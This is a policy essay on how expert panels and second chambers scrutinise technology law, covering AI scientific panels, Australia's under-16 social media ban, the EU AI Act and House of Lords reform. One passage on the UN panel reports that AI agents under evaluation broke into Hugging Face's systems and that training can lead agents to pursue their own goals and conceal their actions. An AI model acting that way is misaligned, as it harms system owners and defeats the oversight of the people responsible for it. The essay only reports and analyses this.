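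The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the Act's most strictly regulated category, it can send the Commission a reasoned warning without being asked. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. Six months after the panel's appointment, its record is too short to judge how readily it will issue alerts or how the Commission will treat them.

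The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) listed the panel's subjects as systemic risks, model classification, evaluation methods and cross-border market supervision. These subjects concern how a law is applied, and the panel has no right to examine a bill. The Commission proposed its changes to the AI Act in late 2025, before it had appointed any panel members.

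Advice on classification could still affect what the law does. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Like the 14-day limit, this threshold is a checkable number that stands in for something harder to agree on. Human embryos develop at much the same pace as they did in 1984, but developers keep getting more capability from less computing, so the threshold will need revising. The Commission can revise it without a new Act, and the panel is well placed to advise when it should.

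### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and its 40 members first met on 3 March 2026. The resolution limits the panel to non-military AI and asks for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, describes a tension in this arrangement, since governments want assessments that take account of political realities but scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed.

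The panel issued a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. The report covered seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first brief on a single subject, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was more useful to a lawmaker. It was published on 21 September, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, that summer. The panel's members concluded that basic security practices had been neglected, but they were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal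 what they do. They also thought the problem for governments was shifting from models to agents. That view could help a drafter decide whether a bill should regulate a model alone or also the tools and permissions a company gives it.

Even a panel that prescribes nothing can influence legislation, because legislators borrow its definitions. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the definition of AI in the UN panel's preliminary report with earlier ones from the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Salvaggio argues that the new definition obscures the people who design and train AI systems more than the earlier ones did, although the report elsewhere blames most harm on their decisions. The criticism may be harsh, since a definition need not mention everything that matters, but a statute that copied this one would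 need separate clauses to specify who is responsible.

Of the bodies that have dealt with technology in this way, the newest have the least contact with bills:

| Body | Role in proposed legislation | Effect of its advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACMD | Ministers must consult it on drug classes; it can also comment on bills | Ministers may decide otherwise |
| OTA | Studied subjects at the request of congressional committees | Congress could ignore it |
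| EU scientific panel | No right to review bills; advises regulators on an existing law | The Commission may investigate after an alert |
| UN panel | None; informs governments and diplomats | No government has to respond |

### What makes governments listen

A legal duty to respond to expert advice does not ensure that a government accepts it. Since 2008, the British government has been required to respond to the annual progress reports of the Climate Change Committee, a standing panel of experts. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) examined the government's responses to 592 recommendations that the committee made between 2009 and 2020. The government accepted 23% of them, but only 2% of those (about three recommendations) in full. It rejected nearly half and gave the rest a non-committal reply.

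A duty to respond, even in the stricter form of a duty to comply or explain, puts reasons on the record but does not produce agreement. MPs debating the Psychoactive Substances Bill could read why May had refused a test of harm, and could have voted for one if they found her reasons weak.

Timing probably matters more. Warnock reported before the government had drafted a bill, and the HFEA's panel had published three reports before ministers asked Parliament to vote on mitochondrial donation. The drugs council gave its first full advice when the bill was nearly through its first house and ministers had already committed to a blanket ban. They then treated most of its advice as a request for exceptions. Early advice is harder to give on AI, because a committee that starts before a bill exists may be studying models that developers have replaced by the time the bill passes.

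Lawmakers also follow scientific advice more readily when the question is one that scientists can answer. Ministers readily accepted advice on whether poppers act on the brain, and Parliament made good use of advice on whether an embryo technique seemed safe. Ministers resisted when the drugs council's science implied that the penalties were wrong. However, easy agreement on narrow questions may only mean that little was at stake, and a committee could raise its acceptance rate by asking for less. Caygill, who studied parliamentary committees that review existing Acts, found that governments were more likely to reject recommendations that called for stronger action. Similarly, CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025) found that the government was less likely to accept recommendations on cutting emissions if they included targets such as a number or a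 deadline.

Cross-party support helped the embryo rules, since free votes meant that no government was embarrassed by the result. The Office of Technology Assessment closed even though its board was designed to secure support from both parties. This may be because members of both parties wanted a settled law on embryos, and scientists, doctors and patients then relied on it, whereas few people outside Congress would notice the loss of one source of reports. For an AI committee, having users who would complain if it closed may matter more than having a board drawn from both parties.

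A government can accept advice and then not follow it, so official replies alone are not enough to judge whether advice was acted on. In 2016 the drugs council advised the government to maintain investment in treatment for opioid users. The government formally accepted this advice but then oversaw large cuts to treatment funding. The former council member who described this also credited the council with wider access to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses.

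A standing committee has an advantage over a temporary inquiry because it can repeat its recommendations. Dudley and colleagues found that the government was nearly five times as likely to accept a repeated recommendation on adapting to climate change as a new one. Repetition may have persuaded ministers, or the committee may have repeated the recommendations it thought they were close to accepting. A committee can also end up repeating its advice for years. In January 2026, the ACMD (2026) told the government that its 2013 recommendations on ketamine were still relevant, and that it was unclear how far anyone had acted on them.

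## Do elected chambers scrutinise technology law any worse?

British ministers can go years without acting on a scientific committee's advice, but an Australian government has to deal with the Senate, because every Act needs a majority of senators and governments rarely have one of their own. If Australia's elected senators examine technology bills about as well as British peers or Canadian senators do, it is hard to attribute the results in Britain and Canada to appointment. New Zealand, which has no second chamber, and the European Parliament offer two more comparisons.

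### How Australian senators get their leverage

Each of the six states elects 12 senators by proportional representation, normally six at a time for six-year terms, and the two territories elect two each. A party wins a seat for roughly every 14% of a state's vote. The House of Representatives has single-member districts, which favour the largest parties. In May 2025 Labor won 94 of the 150 House seats with about 35% of first-preference votes, but held only 28 of the 76 Senate seats after the election. It could reach the 39 votes needed for a majority with either the Greens or the Coalition, the conservative alliance of Liberals and Nationals.

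Six-year terms give senators some protection from short-term swings in public opinion. But most voters choose a party rather than individual candidates, so senators depend on their parties for a winnable place on the list.

Senate committees work in pairs. The legislation committee examines bills and has a government chair. The references committee covers the same subjects but looks into wider questions that the Senate sends it. Its chair comes from outside the government. Both committees take written submissions and question witnesses in public.

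The Australian Senate's record from 2005 to 2009 helps to show how much scrutiny depends on party numbers. John Howard's Coalition government had a Senate majority from July 2005 until it lost office in 2007. Voters had chosen the senators in the usual way, and the chamber's powers had not changed. Yet in September 2005 a committee got only one day of hearings on the bills to finish privatising Telstra, the national telephone company, and the Senate passed them within a week. The following year the government's senators merged the paired committees under government chairs. The Senate restored the pairs in 2009, when no party had a majority.

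### Eight days to pass a social media ban

In 2024 a government without a majority got an equally short inquiry. Its Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill required certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The bill went from introduction to final approval in eight days:

| Date (November 2024) | Step |
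| --- | --- |
| Thursday 21 | The government introduces the bill, and the Senate refers it to a committee |
| Friday 22 | Submissions close |
| Monday 25 | The committee holds its only hearing |
| Tuesday 26 | The committee's report is due |
| Wednesday 27 | The House passes the bill by 102 votes to 13 |
| Thursday 28 | The Senate passes it with amendments by 34 votes to 19 |
| Friday 29 | The House accepts the amendments |

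PBS's *Australia passes social media ban for children under 16* (2024) gives the vote totals, and Michigan Public (2024) reported the House's final approval. John Pane, chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, complained that its invitation to comment arrived at 1.45 pm on the Thursday. He had until the next day to reply, in no more than two pages (Pane, 2024).

The committee received about 15,000 submissions anyway, according to *Dissenting Report from Senator the Hon Matt Canavan* (Canavan, 2024). Reading each for one minute would have taken 250 hours. Canavan, a National senator, also objected that the committee had no time to hear from the eSafety Commissioner, the regulator who would enforce the law. The committee couldn't question individual platforms either, because their trade association came instead and its managing director declined to discuss specific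 companies. Canavan saw no need to hurry, because the ban would not start for another year.

In *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* (2024), the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee called its own timetable "extremely short" and recorded that almost all witnesses and submitters had grave concerns about it. The committee still recommended passing the bill and made eight other recommendations.

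One of these led to a significant change in the final Act, which stops platforms from forcing users to prove their age with government identity documents. InnovationAus' *Australia gets world-first social media age ban* reports that the Coalition backed the bill after securing amendments through the inquiry. Parliament did not adopt another proposal, to review the law within 18 months instead of two years. The Australian Government (2026) published its formal response in June 2026, 19 months after the committee reported and six months after the ban had begun.

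The bill could move quickly because the two largest parties agreed. Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 39, 2024-25* (2024) noted that it had bipartisan support, though some researchers wanted a different approach. Truu's *Children under 16 to be banned from social media* (2024) reported that most senators from small parties and most independents voted against it. Labor didn't need their votes once it had the Coalition's. When a government without a Senate majority finds a partner that is also in a hurry, the Senate moves as fast as it did under Howard.

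### What the first year of the ban has shown

The ban took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts by the middle of the month and more than 310,000 others by March, according to Biometric Update. However, one child can have several accounts, and surveys of children suggest that the ban has had less effect than these totals imply.

The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares a survey from just before Australia's social media ban for under-16s with a follow-up of about 1,000 parents and children three months into it. The share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the share using social media with or without an account fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. A *British Medical Journal*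 study of 408 adolescents found that more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

In the eSafety survey, most children said their wellbeing had changed little or not at all. Three months is a short time, and the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the ban will eventually help. It does explain why so many children kept their accounts. Of those who did, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had guessed their age wrongly.

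In 2024 a trade body for age-checking companies reassured the Senate committee that the technology was accurate enough. The trade body had an interest in selling the checks, but it may have been right, since the more common failure was that platforms did not ask for a check. The committee also recorded a warning that children's use of social media would become more hidden. By the follow-up survey, the share of parents unaware that their child had recently used social media had risen from 23.3% to 33.3%. Even a one-day hearing had produced a useful warning, but senators had only a few days to act on it.

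A more basic flaw was that the Act let the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, demand information from platforms but not documents. In July 2026 the commissioner told another Senate inquiry that cases seeking fines were therefore unlikely to succeed (Maguire, 2026, *Australian regulator says weak powers hinder social-media ban cases*). Nobody can be sure that this would have come up in 2024, but the commissioner was an obvious person to ask whether the law could be enforced, since she would have to enforce it.

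The government's remedy, a bill that would also double the maximum fine, passed the House on 1 July 2026, two days after its introduction, according to Digital Policy Alert. This time the Liberals and the Greens combined to send the bill to an eight-week inquiry. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said platforms would use the delay to delete evidence (McGuirk, 2026, *Australian prime minister condemns delay of changes to child social media ban*). Sarah Henderson, the Liberal communications spokesperson, whose party had voted for the original Act, replied that the government had no factual basis for the claim and should have included the power to demand documents in that Act (Rintoul, *Australia social media ban*).

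In the longer inquiry, the Australian Human Rights Commission supported the bill but warned that the new powers could reach documents belonging to parents and children, and suggested clear limits in the statute. The committee recommended passing the bill unchanged, but said the commissioner should use the powers proportionately (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). Eight weeks had given senators better information than their predecessors had in 2024, but the committee did not use it to improve the text. In early November the maximum fine was still A$49.5 million, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026), which also describes two constitutional challenges to the ban.

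Another inquiry reported too late to have any effect. In *Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025), the Senate Environment and Communications References Committee, which had a Greens chair, recommended postponing the ban until June 2026, but it published this advice only weeks before the start date. The Australian Government (2026) only noted the recommendation.

The Senate has done better on a duty of care, which makes online services responsible for preventing foreseeable harm. This was the 2024 committee's first recommendation, although the government had already announced the policy. The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026) reported that the bill was ready to pass with Greens support in November 2026, after months of negotiation with minor parties. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026)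 confirmed the next day that it had passed. In this case the government had to bargain with people who wanted to discuss the bill's substance.

### New Zealand's select committees

New Zealand abolished its appointed upper house at the end of 1950, and select committees of its single chamber have since done much of a revising chamber's work. Most bills go to a committee straight after their first debate. The committee normally has about six months to take public submissions, hear from submitters, get advice from officials and recommend changes. The House then debates the bill and the recommended changes. The public can therefore comment before the House debates each clause in detail, whereas a second chamber usually takes evidence after the first has finished with the bill.

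A New Zealand bill on violent online material is a good example. In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast the first attack live on Facebook. The government responded with a bill that would let officials order websites to take down illegal material quickly and let the government set up a filter to block it. Internet groups objected that a filter could block lawful pages and that determined users would get round it. The select committee recommended removing the filter, and Parliament passed the rest of the bill in 2021.

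The case is useful because Labour then held 65 of the 120 seats, the first single-party majority since New Zealand adopted proportional representation in 1996, so ministers could have insisted on the filter. The committee stage gave them a reason and a fairly easy way to drop it.

The committee on the Privacy Bill of 2018 made a smaller technical improvement. The original bill would have required organisations to report a data breach that caused or risked harm. The committee raised the threshold to "serious harm", because people who got too many notices about trivial breaches might ignore the important ones. It spent 11 months on the bill, nearly twice the normal limit.

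A New Zealand government with a simple majority in the House can avoid this scrutiny by taking urgency, a procedure that lets the House pass a bill through several stages quickly and, if ministers choose, without a select committee. The coalition that took office in 2023 used urgency for a run of repeals in its first months. In May 2025 it changed the law on equal pay for female-dominated occupations within two days of introducing the bill, which ended 33 existing claims. New Zealand has no second chamber that could have objected. Most bills still go to committee, but this safeguard is weakest when a government is determined to pass a bill.

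In August 2026, New Zealand introduced its own bill to keep under-16s off social media. A standard six-month committee stage would last about 36 times as long as Australia's 2024 inquiry.

### The European Parliament and general-purpose models

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) face voters every five years, but they don't have a government to keep in office. The European Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on the text. No political group in the Parliament has a majority, so the MEPs in charge of a bill have to build one each time.

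The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 based most duties on what an AI system was for, such as screening job applicants. That left a gap for models with no single purpose. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, MEPs had tabled more than 3,000 amendments but had not yet voted on them, so they had time to add duties for the makers of "foundation models". Their version required these developers to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, check the quality of training data and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used. MEPs adopted it in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

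A related duty to summarise training content survived into the final Act. British peers voted repeatedly for comparable disclosure in 2025 and did not get it. MEPs had much more power than peers, since the EU could not pass the Act without them, and they began earlier. But MEPs don't deserve all the credit, because the Council had drafted some provisions on general-purpose AI in 2022.

The Parliament's committees debated in public, but its representatives negotiated the final bargain in trilogues, which are private talks with the Council and the Commission. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding duties. Negotiators reached a compromise in December, after more than 30 hours of talks over three days. It set some duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models above the threshold of 10^25 calculations.

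Neither the Parliament nor the Council had included that threshold in its opening position, so one of the Act's most technical rules emerged from closed negotiations late in the process. The EU's scientific panel can now advise on it. MEPs also gave up their complete ban on live facial recognition in public places and accepted exceptions for the police. They approved the whole package in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with no realistic chance to reopen single clauses.

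After nearly three years of work, the law was still not ready to use. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties, in some cases until August 2028, and the Parliament and Council agreed to a delay in 2026. Companies had also lobbied for more time, so the missing standards probably don't fully explain the delay. But a chamber can spend years on definitions and still misjudge how long it will take to put them into practice.

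### Insulation, majorities and time

Defenders of appointed chambers often credit insulation with benefits that might come from two other things. One is that the government lacks a majority, and the other is that members have time to take evidence. The elected cases combine these in different ways:

| Elected body and bill | Government majority? | Time with evidence | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
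| Australian Senate, Telstra, 2005 | Yes | One day of hearings | Passed within a week |
| Australian Senate, social media ban, 2024 | No, but the opposition agreed | One day of hearings | Safeguard on identity documents |
| Australian Senate committee, enforcement of the ban, 2026 | No | Eight weeks | Recommended no changes |
| New Zealand, online violence, 2021 | Yes | Months | Internet filter removed |
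| European Parliament, AI Act, 2021–24 | No government to support | Years | New duties for general-purpose models |

This comparison gives little support to the idea that insulation from elections improves scrutiny. MEPs and New Zealand MPs made large changes to legislation without it. Canadian senators had it under Harper and still changed very little, and British peers grew bolder after 1999 although their seats were no more secure than before. Appointing independents can stop a government from controlling a chamber, but so can proportional representation.

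Votes on social media restrictions for under-16s, a good test case, do not suggest that members insulated from elections are better at resisting popular but poorly tested policies. Most elected Australian senators outside the main parties voted against their country's ban, while nearly all the Crossbench peers who voted backed the British amendment. The two texts differed, though, and elections may have encouraged dissent among Australian senators from small parties, since these senators often appeal to voters who dislike what the big parties agree on.

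The lack of a government majority matters more, but only if someone whose votes the government needs wants a proper inquiry. The Coalition did not insist on one in 2024, but in 2026 it and the Greens did, and the government had to wait. For a future AI bill, whether the largest parties already agree may therefore matter more than how many parties are in the chamber.

Spending time on evidence seems to help most when ministers have not yet committed themselves and the people hearing the evidence can rewrite the bill. New Zealand's committees usually meet both conditions. The Australian references committee met neither in 2025, because the ban was already law. But the time available partly depends on party control, since whoever has the votes usually sets the timetable. The New Zealand filter is the only case here in which a government with a majority allowed a long inquiry and then gave way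 on an important point, and one case is too few to tell whether time or votes matter more.

The comparisons favour both of these over insulation, but a few countries can't support a firm conclusion. Their voting systems, party discipline and constitutions all differ, and the bills compared had attracted attention, so they are a poor sample of ordinary technology law. Comparing a chamber with itself, as in Australia around 2005, avoids some of these problems. Even then, the bills that governments rush tend to be popular or politically urgent, and members might have left them unchanged however long they had. A more informative comparison would use similar bills in one chamber that got more or less time by accident, for instance because some arrived just before a summer recess.

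## What does insulation from voters cost in legitimacy?

The Australian, New Zealand and European cases suggest that insulating reviewers from voters does little by itself to improve scrutiny, which makes the loss of accountability harder to justify. British voters must obey laws that peers in the House of Lords help to make, but they cannot vote the peers out. Political philosophers have long argued about how much this matters. The question became a practical one again in April 2026, when a bill that MPs had passed ran out of time in the Lords.

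### Experts and bosses

The democratic objection to an appointed chamber has four premises:

1. Laws bind everyone, including people who disagree with them, so each citizen has a right to an equal say in making them.
2. An equal say includes the power to remove lawmakers.
3. Knowing more about a subject does not give anyone the right to make rules about it.
4. Members of an appointed chamber help to make the law.

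Anyone who accepts all four must conclude that such a chamber wrongs citizens even when it improves their laws.

Waldron uses the idea of an equal say to argue against letting judges strike down statutes. Citizens disagree in good faith about rights, he says, and a process that counts them all equally settles the matter more fairly than a vote among a few judges. Much the same argument could apply to a vote among peers.

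Indirect choice by voters works tolerably well for cabinet ministers but badly for life peers. Voters elect the MPs who keep the prime minister in office, and the prime minister appoints both groups, but the next prime minister can dismiss only the ministers. Someone who joined the Lords in 1990 could be voting on AI bills in 2026, even though voters' only indirect say in that appointment came from the 1987 election.

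In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund makes the best-known argument against basing authority on knowledge. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but he denies that this entitles those people to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what a patient should eat but has no authority to make the patient eat it. For Estlund, authority over other people has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and no list of experts would be, because people reasonably disagree about who the experts are. A machine-learning researcher, an employment lawyer and a trade unionist could each claim to know what matters most in a bill on automated hiring, and choosing between them means taking a side in that disagreement. Estlund also worries that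 an educated elite may have biases that nobody has identified, and that these could do more harm than its knowledge does good.

He argues against rule by experts, but peers do not rule, since the Commons can override them on most bills. His argument applies more strongly to the Canadian Senate, which can block a law permanently, and hardly at all to a law commission.

### Three defences

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' say in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Central banks and courts rely heavily on output legitimacy, and peers could claim some too if they make laws work better.

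But someone has to decide which results are good. Output legitimacy is a fair defence of peers correcting a contradictory clause, because nearly everyone gains, but a poor defence of their votes on AI and copyright, where writers and AI developers wanted different results. Scharpf thought that this kind of legitimacy covered a limited range of problems.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) that democracy sometimes requires taking decisions away from elected politicians. One of his examples is criminal sentencing, where politicians who fear looking soft on crime keep raising penalties, even if most voters would not want this after considering the evidence. Pettit would give sentencing policy to a commission of experts and members of the public, with parliament keeping ultimate control.

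That is a better defence of specialised bodies than of upper houses. Parliament gives such a body a specific task, as it did when it put the HFEA in charge of licensing embryo research, and can take that task back. A similar body could set the amount of computing above which an AI law applies. The Lords votes on every subject, and nobody delegated AI policy to it.

Peers usually offer a more modest defence, that they only ask MPs to think again. If peers only add an argument and MPs still make the final decision, peers have taken no power from them.

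### When delay decides the outcome

Sometimes this is a fair description. In October 2015 the House of Lords voted to delay regulations that would have cut tax credits, an income supplement for low-paid workers and families. A month later the Chancellor dropped the cuts, although the government had a Commons majority and could have tried again. Ministers also commissioned a review of how to curb the Lords' power over secondary legislation.

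It is much less accurate when time runs out before MPs can respond. Ministers control most of the Commons timetable and can bring a lost bill back, but backbenchers have only a few Fridays a year for their bills. Those bills also cannot carry over into the next session, as the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?* explains.

Peers had stopped backbench bills before. In 2014 they ended debate on a bill for a referendum on EU membership, and in 2023 a small group prolonged debate on a bill to ban hunting trophy imports until time ran out. Matthew England of the Hansard Society notes that MPs tried to pass each bill again in the following session and failed. The elected side can still win if a government takes up the cause, as ministers did when they passed their own referendum Act after the 2015 election. Similarly, in Canada, a member's bill on Indigenous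 rights passed the Commons in 2018 but died in the Senate in 2019. A government bill with much the same aim became law two years later.

The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill had no such rescue. Kim Leadbeater, a Labour backbencher, introduced it in October 2024. It would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live seek help to die, if two doctors and an expert panel approved. MPs backed it in free votes, by 330 to 275 in November 2024 and by 314 to 291 the following June. Peers gave it a second reading without a vote and set up a committee to take evidence, then tabled more than 1,200 amendments. They debated these for 14 days before the session ended, but would have needed to deal with about 86 a day to finish.

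Blackburn (2026) reports that Lord Falconer, who sponsored the assisted dying bill in the Lords, accused its opponents of "pure obstructionism". Chesher (2026) reports in *Assisted dying bill runs out of time* that the opponents called the bill "hopelessly flawed". Both complaints could be justified, because opponents of a bad bill can use up time by raising its real problems.

MPs could in theory have overridden the Lords, because failing to finish a bill counts as rejecting it under the Parliament Acts. But they would have had to pass the identical text again, with any changes attached only as "suggested amendments", which England says the Lords has never accepted. Nobody has ever used the Acts for a private member's bill, and backbenchers cannot set the timetable for their bills. The Lords can therefore come close to vetoing a backbencher's bill, even though it can only delay government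 bills.

Another Labour MP, Lauren Edwards, brought the bill back, and on 11 September 2026 the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270 (Associated Press, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, 2026). Support fell from 314 votes to 270, and opposition slightly, from 291 to 286. Nugent's *UK End of Life Bill falls* (2026) attributes the result mainly to Labour MPs who stayed away. More than 50 did not vote, compared with about 20 on each earlier occasion.

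The Lords' handling of the bill makes it hard to maintain that the Lords takes no power from the elected house. Its defenders can say that MPs did think again, and decided differently. The Royal College of Psychiatrists and other medical bodies had serious concerns, and the bill had started without the departmental preparation that a government bill gets. But peers had agreed only three amendments and never sent MPs a revised text, so MPs got the delay without the revision that is supposed to justify it. If peers had finished in the spring, MPs could have accepted or rejected each change, and the bill would probably have become law.

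Appointment is only partly to blame, because the Lords' loose procedure also helped opponents use up the available time. Elected American senators use similar rules to block bills by prolonging debate, though voters can remove those senators, unlike peers. A government's AI bill would be at less risk than a backbencher's, unless it started in the Lords or arrived too close to an election for MPs to pass it twice.

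### Patronage, donors and outside jobs

The objection so far would apply even to a chamber of experts chosen purely on merit. British prime ministers also appoint members for reasons other than expertise, and no law limits how many they appoint. Horne (2026), in *The Challenge of Lords Reform*, counts 148 new life peers under Keir Starmer, or about 74 a year. The appointments commission can only advise. In 2020 it advised against appointing Peter Cruddas, a Conservative donor, but Boris Johnson appointed him anyway. Horne, a lawyer who has advised committees in both houses, wants to keep an appointed chamber but thinks this patronage damages public trust.

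The appointment of party donors is the most embarrassing part of the problem. In 2021 the Sunday Times and openDemocracy reported that 15 of the last 16 Conservative Party treasurers had been offered a peerage. In a 2015 study of nominations to the Lords, Mell, Radford and Thévoz found that large donors were nominated far more often than chance could explain. This does not prove that anyone bought a seat, since large donors often work for their party too. Canada's advisory board did not end similar suspicions there, as the argument over senators' Liberal ties shows.

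Patronage also makes the House large. In *Written Evidence (RAP0014)*, Ballinger put the number of life members at 742, compared with 650 MPs in the Commons. In 2017 a committee set up by the Lord Speaker proposed a cap of 600, with one appointment for every two departures until the House shrank to that size. New members would serve a single 15-year term, and the parties would share political appointments according to election results. The House agreed, and Theresa May, then prime minister, welcomed the plan. But later prime ministers could ignore it, and new appointments reversed the reduction, according to UK Parliament's *Number of appointments made by PM to House of Lords has undone progress*.

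Stephen Barber estimated in *Written Evidence RAP0006* that about 28 of these members never attended and another 127 attended very little. Together they make up about a fifth of the life members.

Most peers receive a daily allowance for attending rather than a salary, so many keep other jobs. The House bans them from lobbying colleagues for payment, but they may work for companies with an interest in legislation. In 2025 the Guardian reported that companies had paid 91 peers for political or policy advice. But a strict ban on outside work would deprive the chamber of much of its current knowledge.

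Polls suggest that few people would choose an appointed house. In a 2017 poll for the Electoral Reform Society, 62% wanted an elected chamber and 10% an appointed one. Yet when Russell asked the public in 2007 what made a second chamber legitimate, more people stressed a trustworthy appointments process and careful work on bills than stressed having elected members. People may object more to how peers are appointed than to their being unelected. If so, limits on patronage could restore a good deal of trust without elections.

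### Removing members, and the next proposals

Parliament's recent changes have dealt more with who leaves the Lords than with who joins. The Act that removed the hereditary peers in April 2026 ended a privilege that was hard to defend. Some of them had technically won elections, but one by-election in 2016 had seven candidates and only three voters, all Liberal Democrat peers. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lawlor, a Conservative life peer, nonetheless thought the hereditary peers had more legitimacy than appointed members because they gave more time, effort and skill to the House. She was in effect claiming output legitimacy for people who had no input legitimacy.

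Labour's 2024 manifesto had also promised a retirement age of 80 and a participation requirement. The Lords appointed a committee in December 2025 rather than legislating at once. Its task included finding options that would not need an Act, according to the House of Lords' *Retirement and Participation Committee* page. The committee's report of 15 July 2026 recommended starting with a retirement age of 85 in July 2029 and lowering it one year at a time to 80. Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a mandatory retirement age* (2026) quotes the committee's aim of avoiding a "cliff edge of departures".

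A written answer of 23 September, UK Parliament's *Peers* (2026), gives the number of current members who would have to leave. Added up, the figures are:

| Group | Age limit of 80 from July 2029 | Phased plan, first year | Phased plan, by July 2034 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | 63 | 40 | 87 |
| Crossbench | 68 | 38 | 93 |
| Labour | 72 | 42 | 109 |
| Liberal Democrat | 32 | 18 | 42 |
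| Other | 15 | 9 | 22 |
| Total | 250 | 147 | 353 |

The phased total is higher because more members will have grown old by 2034. Some would die or retire before then in any case.

A retirement age could increase patronage unless the law also limits appointments. Replacing all 353 retiring members over five years would take about 70 appointments a year, close to Starmer's rate. The House would be younger but no smaller, and a prime minister who served for those five years could choose nearly half of it.

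The committee also recommended that members attend at least 20% of sitting days, averaged over two sessions. That would be 30 days in a year with 150 sitting days. According to Full Fact, members currently need to attend only one day in a session of six months or more. Barber warned that a threshold might bring inactive peers back just often enough to keep their seats. It could also push out a busy AI researcher who attends only for technology bills.

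Ballinger would prefer fixed terms of 15 or 20 years, which would treat members appointed at 40 and at 65 alike. A single long term would also end life membership without making anyone seek reappointment. The government promised to respond to the committee by the end of 2026.

Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, has wanted to go much further. The ten-point plan in *Head North*, a book he co-wrote, includes a senate of the nations and regions (Morgan, 2026, *Will Burnham govern by the book and have a written constitution*). In June, he said a first stage could be indirect election linked to a general election, possibly in 2029 or later (Mahmood, 2026, *Andy Burnham says he won’t hold back on early changes*). Parties might, for example, receive seats in each region according to their share of the vote there. Burnham objected that the Lords came largely from in and around London, and called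 it "quite scandalous" that half the legislature was unelected.

The plan is a long way from becoming law. Green thought fundamental change unlikely before the next general election, in *A Burnham premiership looks promising for constitutional reform*. Baroness Smith of Llanfaes, at 30 the youngest peer, has introduced a bill to speed it up. Mortimer (2026) reports in *The Plaid Cymru Baroness Holding Burnham’s Feet to the Fire* that Smith objects particularly to "a job for life". The bill would make ministers consult the public within six months on replacing the Lords, and respond within another six.

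### A mandate or restraint

In *Reform of the House of Lords is long overdue* (2026), the Labour MP Simon Opher argues that only convention stops a handful of peers from blocking what MPs have passed, and that the assisted dying bill showed how weak this protection is. He admires many individual peers and would still like lawyers, doctors and business people to serve in a new chamber.

Horne replies that peers do careful work because they do not have to campaign, and that many Crossbenchers would never stand for election. More salaried politicians might not improve Parliament's reputation either. Olivia Barber (2026) reports in *Reform MP says the House of Lords does not need to be abolished* that the Reform UK MP Andrew Rosindell also opposes "another elected chamber". Horne proposes a legal cap on the size of the House and an appointments commission that can block unsuitable nominees. These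 would answer most complaints about patronage, but voters would still have no way to remove a peer.

Election would not necessarily do so either. The coalition government's House of Lords Reform Bill of 2012 would have had voters elect 80% of members for single 15-year terms. The long term was meant to keep members independent of their parties. They would have taken office with voters' consent, but without the accountability that comes from having to seek re-election. Ministers abandoned the bill after 91 Conservative MPs rebelled.

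Members tend to hold back because they have no electoral mandate. Some peers stopped supporting Kidron's disclosure rules in 2025 because they thought the elected house should prevail, and Canadian senators left the main policy choices in Bill C-22 to the government. This restraint protects democracy, but it makes review weakest on the points that ministers care about most. Ministers who expect peers to give way eventually can concede the details and wait. An appointed chamber is therefore unlikely to correct an AI bill whose main flaw is the government's central policy.

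An electoral mandate could create the opposite problem, a second chamber that challenges the Commons. Labour won 63% of Commons seats in 2024 with 34% of the vote, so members of a proportionally elected senate could claim to represent voters better than MPs do. In 1975, Australian senators held up the budget to force an election, and the governor-general dismissed the prime minister. Day to day, party control is a more likely danger, particularly under a list system like Australia's.

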